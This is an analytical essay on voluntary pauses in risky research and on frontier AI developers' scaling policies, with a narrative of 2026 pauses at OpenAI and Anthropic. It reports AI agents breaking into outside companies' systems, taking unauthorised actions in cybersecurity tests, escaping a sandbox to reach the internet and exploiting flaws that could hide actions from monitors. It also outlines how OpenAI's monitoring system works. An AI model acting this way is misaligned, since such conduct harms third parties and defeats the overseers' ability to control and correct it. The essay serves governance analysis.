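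Scientists who ignored the NIH guidelines could lose their grants. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and the NIH took away some of his funding. But the guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research. Congress considered bills to cover those companies but did not pass any.

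The rules soon affected a commercial race. In 1978, a Harvard team and the startup Genentech were both trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. The Harvard team planned to use natural human DNA, which required the strictest containment, so they went to a British government laboratory built for biological weapons work, where the experiment failed. Genentech and its academic partners assembled the gene from chemicals, which freed them from most of these restrictions, and they announced success that September. They might well have won anyway, because their method was good, but the safety rules had made Harvard's route much slower than theirs. The NIH began to relax its guidelines within months, as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared.

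In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. They included Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, who had caused a public outcry by each producing versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers extended the halt and lifted it after a year, although those who needed American funding had to wait for new government rules. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups, the two leading ones, gave up less than it might seem, because they had already done their most important experiments and published them during the pause. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding similar work on influenza and two other viruses, and it did not resume until December 2017. This second pause applied only to federal money, so privately funded researchers could legally have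 continued.

The norm against creating gene-edited babies had much wider support, but a single scientist broke it. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. Chinese government guidelines already forbade it. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later.

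He needed only a small team and the help of a fertility clinic, and his group forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some advised against them, but none made them public. His university dismissed him. In December 2019, a Chinese court found that he had acted for fame and profit, and sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment probably deterred others, but it came after the children were born. Commercial interest in embryo editing has since grown. In 2025, an American startup called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe.

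### How a commercial race differs

| Case | Coverage | Gain from defecting | Who could see it | Sanction | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | CMA members, with about a third of plants | A better reputation at little cost | The CMA, mostly through companies' own reports | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Since 1989, with outside certification from 2005 |
| INPO | Every operator of a commercial American reactor | Lower costs for a while | Engineers from other utilities | Dearer insurance, lost jobs, an NRC shutdown | Since 1979 |
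| Recombinant DNA pause | Scientists worldwide, by request | Publishing first | Colleagues and journals | Disapproval, and later the loss of grants | Seven months, then guidelines |
| H5N1 pause | 39 researchers | Publishing first | Colleagues and funders | Disapproval, possible loss of funding | One year |
| Gene-editing norm | All scientists, in principle | Fame and perhaps profit | A few confidants | Dismissal and prison | Broken within three years |

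Five cases are too few to show how often restraint works, but the table suggests that Responsible Care and the gene-editing norm failed because the people who could see a defection did not act in time. INPO lasted because its inspectors could impose consequences on a plant's owner. The two research pauses held because they required scientists to give up little more than a few months' lead.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary schemes can play an important part in making frontier AI safer. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations partly supports this. Its members share their mistakes and let each other's engineers inspect their plants, and have continued to do so even where they now compete for customers. But their reactors are similar and they have few technical secrets to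 protect. The Deepwater Horizon commission warned that oil companies might resist such inspections because they could expose confidential technology. This would be a bigger problem for AI developers, whose methods are a large part of what they sell. The commission also noted that companies would want assurance that a joint safety effort could not expose them to antitrust claims.

Chemical companies compete more like AI developers do, so their record is discouraging. Members of Responsible Care promised only to manage their businesses better, not to stop making a product or let a rival get ahead, and they still failed to cut their pollution any faster than other companies. A promise to halt a valuable project would give companies a much stronger reason to cheat, though it might also be easier to check than a promise to manage waste well.

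The biologists' pauses are closer to an example of a gate holding, because scientists stopped specific experiments while they worked out what precautions to take. But most of those scientists depended on a few public funders, which could make following the agreement a condition of future grants. Frontier AI developers are funded by investors and customers, who may well reward a company that doesn't pause.

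## What AI developers' policies say about rivals who do not pause

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have written policies on what they might do if a rival reaches a dangerous level of capability without good safeguards, and all three have left themselves room to go ahead. The wording of a policy determines what the company would have to break or rewrite to continue, though it can't prove how the company will behave under pressure.

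### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A footnote made an exception for extreme emergencies. Anthropic might loosen its rules, in consultation with governments, if a clearly malicious actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception would not have covered an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards.

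Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, extended the exception to competitors. Under a footnote, if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards because it would be adding little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote was still in version 2.2, from May 2025, although that document opened with an unqualified commitment.

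Also in May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic developed better filters for dangerous content to comply with its policy, so the policy did affect what it built. But Anthropic says it could do this at reasonable cost, so the episode doesn't show whether it would have accepted an expensive hold.

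### Why Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations

Version 3.0 replaced the general promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post published the same day.

One problem was that Anthropic's tests no longer gave clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic chose to add safeguards when the risk was uncertain, but it found that this uncertainty was a weak argument for other companies or governments to do the same.

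Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead. Finally, the higher safety levels might require measures that no company can take alone. Anthropic gives the example of protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

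Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version keeps this division, though Anthropic has changed some definitions:

| Danger from a model | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
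| It helps people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| It replaces the rare experts needed to develop new types of weapon | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
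| It automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and test its models' behaviour systematically | A strong argument that neither a powerful state, nor the developer's own chief executive, nor the model itself is likely to cause a catastrophe |

The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations grows with the danger. It expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons, but for automated research it writes that it cannot guarantee safety unilaterally. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public targets, not "hard commitments".

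The recommended level of security depends partly on how many countries and companies have joined a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers must protect their weights against the strongest attackers outside the regime, but members need not treat each other as threats. Each country or company that joins could therefore make the gate easier for the others to meet, which is a reason to expand membership even while some remain outside.

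### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. It calls these promises *competitor-contingent commitments* because they apply only if its rivals meet a stated condition. They appear in an appendix to its policy. The latest version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026 and was still current in early December.

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but fell below that threshold would not trigger either promise.

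Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Since delaying uses up the lead, the delay has a time limit that doesn't depend on whether the safety work is finished. A company with a lead of a few weeks could be free to continue a few weeks later.

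If several developers are close together and there is strong evidence that all the others can make good safety arguments for their highly capable models, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its rivals' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does. This prevents Anthropic from being the only careless developer among them. It is probably the easiest promise to keep, because rivals that had already added strong safeguards would have less of an advantage over a company that stopped to add its own.

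Anthropic's remaining promise is to make a "significant effort" to match any individual safeguard of a rival's that is significantly better than its own and that it could adopt at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

None of these promises covers the case where a capable rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic then has no obligation to delay, although it gives this danger as its reason for rewriting the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases outside the appendix.

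This gap had become real by November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count progress it expects but hasn't yet observed.

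Under the policy, Anthropic's obligations depended on its competitors if a highly capable model was imminent. Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else would soon have such a model, since OpenAI's best model was about level with its own. Strong evidence that every close rival could contain the risk would also have been difficult to find, because OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems a few months earlier. So the policy probably didn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models that month anyway (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and its chief executive described the company's actions as voluntary.

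### Extra approval when rivals' risk decides the matter

If Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because rivals already impose a high level of risk, it must argue this in one of the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. It must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

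If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to continue, Anthropic's executives need explicit approval from the board and the independent trust, rather than only having to inform them. This is a real obstacle because the executives must defend the decision to people who don't run the company day to day. The policy also creates a record by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small.

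However, the obstacle is still inside the company, and the policy contains no test for when marginal risk plays a major role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October 2026 share filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Outside reviewers have a smaller role, since their comments can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop it. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The trust approves the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly unredacted version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

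### OpenAI's exception and the other companies

OpenAI's safety requirements apply by default, but in April 2025 it set four conditions for adjusting them if a rival releases a poorly safeguarded system. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

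OpenAI could plausibly meet the condition about overall risk for help with cyberattacks that a rival's model already gives to anyone, but rarely for accidents inside its own laboratory. The promise to stay more protective than the rival guarantees little if the rival has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could remove most of its own and still have more.

The public acknowledgement may be the most useful condition, because outsiders would learn that OpenAI had lowered its requirements and could ask for the evidence. But OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change or remove the exception.

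Google DeepMind's exception was broader and, unlike OpenAI's, had no list of conditions. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant developers apply them, so its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three leading companies published language about rivals with weaker safeguards between October 2024 and April 2025. They may have copied each other or noticed the same problem independently.

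Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same, Meta's model might not count as unique, and Meta could then continue without invoking an exception or announcing anything.

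xAI used test scores instead. In August 2025, it set a limit on releases under which its model should answer fewer than one in 20 questions from a set of forbidden ones, and another under which the model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Neither limit changes with the behaviour of rivals. They are limits on deployment, however, so xAI could pass them by adding filters to a finished model and would have no reason to stop a training run.

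Among Chinese developers, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing. The framework sorts test results into three zones: green allows ordinary release, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red calls for suspending development, deployment or both. The laboratory is a state-backed research institute that depends less on sales than DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which makes such a rule easier to adopt. Z.ai, a commercial developer, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold.

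Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed the same commitments, which make no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can take its rivals into account when it defines acceptable risk, much as Meta did.

### The dispute over version 3

Critics of the rewrite argue that Anthropic broke a binding promise. A promise to pause is valuable only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened. The company had already benefited from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. An employee who turned down another company because of the promise to pause can fairly feel misled.

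Anthropic doesn't seem to have rewritten its policy to escape the requirement for automated research, although the timing adds to the suspicion. Under the old policy, once a model crossed a threshold for automated research, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed that threshold. But it published a report on its newest model's sabotage risk that same day, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic was more worried about the requirements at higher thresholds, and it said openly that it wanted to change the policy before it reached them.

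Defenders correctly reply that Anthropic broke no contract, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But this doesn't fully answer the critics. Anthropic credits the old policy with making its staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and those requirements would have had much less effect if staff and outsiders had all understood them as optional. GovAI also described the original version as a commitment to pause, which supports the critics on what Anthropic had promised, though not on whether it was wrong to change the policy.

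A better defence is that keeping the promise would have done harm. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* in February 2026 that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. Whether a lone pause would raise total risk depends on how close and how dangerous those competitors are. But the older policy already addressed this problem with a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a reckless rival reached the same threshold.

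The rewrite made a bigger difference to what happens when nobody knows how safe the rivals are. Under version 2, Anthropic would hold unless it found that a rival had passed the threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic may continue unless it has clear evidence that it is far ahead, or strong evidence that its rivals are safe. With perfect information, the two rules would often lead to the same decision, but AI developers keep their strongest models and many of their safety problems secret, so uncertainty is normal.

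I think the argument for version 3 most likely to persuade a sceptic is that it makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest about dangerous models. The old policy might have required safeguards that no company could build alone, and so a pause with no foreseeable end. A company facing such a pause has a strong incentive to read ambiguous test results as putting its model just below the threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous without having to shut down its business, and its Risk Reports must disclose where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry. Both are useful to governments and the public. But this argument justifies dropping only the promises that Anthropic could not keep. It could have kept a smaller unconditional promise, such as pausing for a fixed period at each threshold while outside reviewers examined the evidence.

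GovAI adds that the wording matters beyond one company because frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. These laws mostly require developers to publish a framework and follow it, and let the companies decide how strict it is. If the best-known framework no longer contains a general promise to pause, other companies will find it easier to leave one out of theirs.

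Amodei defends the broader strategy that the policy is part of. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argues that a leading company with good practices leads others to improve theirs, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own.

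In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a leading company speeds up its rivals as well as improving their practices, and that Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully. Much of their disagreement is about how safe the best current practice is. Getting every developer to adopt it is worth some extra speed if it would make powerful AI acceptably safe, but if it falls far short, the race to the top leads to dangerous AI sooner.

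Amodei makes one promise that doesn't depend on rivals. He writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it was possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise is stronger than anything in the policy's appendix, but it depends entirely on what the company believes.

### Who goes first, and who decides

Conditional promises to pause can deadlock. If two developers each promise to pause once there is strong evidence that the other has paused, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word, because neither has that evidence. The promises would keep both developers paused if they had already paused, but they don't require either to pause first.

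Anthropic's promise about well-safeguarded rivals depends on those rivals' safety arguments rather than on whether they have paused. But strong safety arguments can take months of work, which a racing company will be reluctant to do first. If every developer waits for the others, no developer will produce these arguments.

A single careless developer could give OpenAI grounds to lower its requirements and leave Anthropic with no obligation to delay, even if every other developer had excellent safeguards. This becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. For example, if each close rival independently has an 80% chance of meeting Anthropic's standard, the chance that all of them meet it is 51% with three rivals and 26% with six.

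A developer can take a small step without waiting for its rivals to act. Anthropic has tried this with a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to help improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A wait this short does the developer little harm if rivals ignore it, and a longer one becomes less risky if they copy it. Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But Mowshowitz interprets the company's share filing to mean that it will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, beyond admitting outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI.

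Each company currently decides for itself whether a condition has been met, and even its judgement about its own models can be difficult to check. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than the factor of two that would cross its threshold. According to Zinner, the evaluator METR, which had access to the private version of that report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

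Outside readers could not settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic removed it because it might help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable for a company in a race, and OpenAI would have the same reason to withhold its evidence from Anthropic. But Anthropic would need that evidence to judge whether OpenAI was safe enough for Anthropic's promise to delay to apply.

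An evaluator with access to several companies could avoid part of this problem. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk even though it had to leave out much of the evidence, so in principle it could tell one developer that another had met a condition without revealing how. The developers would need to trust its judgement and agree in advance on what happens when it can't tell whether a condition has been met. METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its researchers were unsure how to weigh it.

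## Pauses that fell on single AI developers in 2026

The leading developers' policies let them continue if a rival won't stop, so their actions in 2026 are better evidence than their promises. On July 30, Axios reported a growing view among American AI companies that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. By early August, OpenAI had stopped part of its training anyway.

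Work stopped at OpenAI or Anthropic five times between April and October. These pauses are natural experiments, since events rather than researchers made it possible to compare a company that stopped with one that didn't. They are imperfect experiments because the companies usually chose when to stop and how much work to stop.

### Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and argued that it was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The main worry was that the model could find and exploit flaws in software. In June, Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 was open only to partners in Glasswing, Anthropic's software security programme (The Tech Outlook, 2026, *Anthropic suspends access to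 Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

The public therefore waited about two months for a restricted version. Anthropic itself chose to hold the model at release, the least burdensome kind of pause for a developer. The hold ended when Anthropic found a way to sell most of the model's abilities without the most dangerous ones.

Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users had complained about its safeguards blocking too much. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, a policy it said carried "real costs for us with customers". A rival with weaker safeguards could offer those customers more privacy and fewer refusals.

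### The Commerce Department's order

At 5:21 pm on June 12, a few days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

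The directive didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. The government put no similar controls on GPT-5.5. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

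In late June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. The Commerce Department could bring back the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

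OpenAI was in a good position to take Anthropic's customers, but the government put pressure on it too, asking it to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on June 26 that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". Customers who lost Fable could still switch to GPT-5.5, but for at least the last few days of the order, neither company was selling its best model without restrictions.

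This is the only one of the five cases in which the company had no say, so its willingness to stop can't explain the result. But we can learn little from the order about stopping development, because it was aimed at access to finished models. The ban on foreign employees probably affected research most, because they lost their best tools at a company where AI was writing most of the code.

The order also came during a political fight. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser whom Kahn quotes, couldn't tell whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic or were just extreme about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing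 its product as a weapon. If he is right, a developer that openly reports a danger may attract restrictions that a less open rival avoids. That would be another disadvantage of a unilateral gate, and would give developers a reason to withhold worrying test results.

### OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, and of four other services. OpenAI did not notice at the time. When it found out, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided project by project whether research was safe to resume.

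OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it disclosed on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, while it trained smaller models to test its safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

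Most of OpenAI's work continued during the pause. The company wrote in its public affairs newsletter, The Prompt, that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". ChatGPT stayed online, and Altman wrote that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect "further-out releases".

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-ins and the results of tests on Astra, a model it was preparing to release. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required such steps at the Critical level.

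The timing suggests that the written gate did not cause the two-week pause. TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when its slowdown began, but a two-week pause that was over by August 18 must have started by August 4, three days before the announcement about Astra. OpenAI probably improvised the pause after the break-ins. The framework did affect the later restrictions on Astra, and a "significant number" of projects involving Astra were still paused on August 18.

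OpenAI did not publish the standard of evidence it would require before starting its largest run. It wanted better safeguards and more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend and responds to human oversight. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met it or had just stopped waiting.

### What the 20% pays for

The two-week stop was temporary, but OpenAI also took on a permanent burden. Its new monitoring system is in effect a small gate that can pause activity at any point in training. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious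 kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI says its new safety monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens during reinforcement learning and testing as well as when customers use a product. If the monitored inference made up a quarter of OpenAI's total computing, the overhead would be 5% of the total. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose the actual share but said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

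Over time, the monitoring could cost more than the pause. The pause lasted two weeks, about 4% of a year, and affected only some training. A 5% overhead on all computing would cost a similar amount every year. But the monitoring may also save money if it catches a faulty training run early.

### Anthropic's pause comes to light

On August 14, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its new risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a role reversal, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

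Around September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training. In July, it had reported three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It then stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Most of that training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

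Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features for a time. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), the transfers began in April, so the July incidents can't have caused all of them. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Those criteria are closer to a proper gate than the conditions OpenAI published for its largest run, because the teams knew in advance what they had to achieve.

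Anthropic's two statements don't strictly contradict each other. It said in August that it need not pause if its safeguards were in place, and it had paused some training to put safeguards in place. But the pause lasted several weeks after the July incidents, so it was probably still in force or had just ended at the time of the August statement. Readers of that statement would reasonably have thought Anthropic was training at full speed.

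For part of the summer, the two leading developers were probably both holding back some reinforcement learning, while the press described one as slowing down and the other as refusing to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a credible sign that a rival is slowing down can be enough to make a firm slow down too. Anthropic could have given such a sign in August by publishing what it was doing. It may have had good reasons to wait, since it was still investigating the incidents, but the delay shows how easily each company could overestimate the other's speed.

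### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI research agent gained limited access to the internet from an environment that was meant to prevent it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and the alert reached a human review team within three more, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI pauses frontier model training again* (2026). OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones, but still suspended training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any internal use that let them operate tools. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models continued as normal.

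OpenAI announced the pause on September 25. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI advanced. Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents acted unexpectedly on government websites. It attributed the pause to the agent that had reached the internet rather than to those incidents.

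OpenAI resumed training on October 1. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the pause as 11 days, so OpenAI had stopped on the day of the incident. (A short Reuters report carried by KSL dates the incident to September 2, apparently an error for September 20.) OpenAI did not restart the run in which the incident happened. It planned a new run with more work on alignment, so it lost whatever it had spent on the old run as well as the 11 days.

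OpenAI used the pause to test its defences. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws that OpenAI had not known about, which it then fixed. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, so the exercise helped other companies too. OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training. The option value of waiting can justify a hold like this one, because OpenAI learned things during it that waiting alone would not have revealed.

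The two pauses led to better safeguards, but not reliable ones. OpenAI missed the July break-ins while they were happening but caught the September incident within minutes. However, the September incident happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research environments. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

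OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have kept waiting during those weeks. A commitment that depends on a competitor's decisions is hard to carry out if the competitor announces them this late.

### What the rivals were doing

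| What stopped | Who decided | How long | What the closest rival was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos, from April | Anthropic | About two months, until a safeguarded version went on sale | OpenAI continued its own releases |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 12 | Commerce Department | 18 days | OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 but delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
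| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, from early August or before | OpenAI | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Anthropic had paused some of its own training |
| Some of Anthropic's reinforcement learning, after the July incidents | Anthropic | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some training during the same period |
| OpenAI's frontier training and evaluation, from September 20 | OpenAI | 11 days | Anthropic had resumed most of its training |

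The last case was the only one in which a developer stopped important training while its closest rival had mostly returned to normal, and that pause lasted 11 days. In the two summer cases, both leaders were slowing down, so neither had much chance to pull ahead of the other. Google and other developers could have gained on both. Google did move closer to the frontier in October, but it might have done so without the pauses.

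### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Forlini. That is trivial for OpenAI, which takes in $15 million in less than four hours, based on its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of about $40 billion in August. The cost of idle researchers, abandoned training and later releases could be far larger.

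One internal measure suggests that research continued at a high rate. In mid-August, close to the time of the two-week pause, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The measure ignores the size of experiments, so a company that replaced one huge training run with many small ones could set a record while making slower progress. Some of the experiments may also have been tests of the new safeguards. Still, the record number of experiments makes it unlikely that research had stopped.

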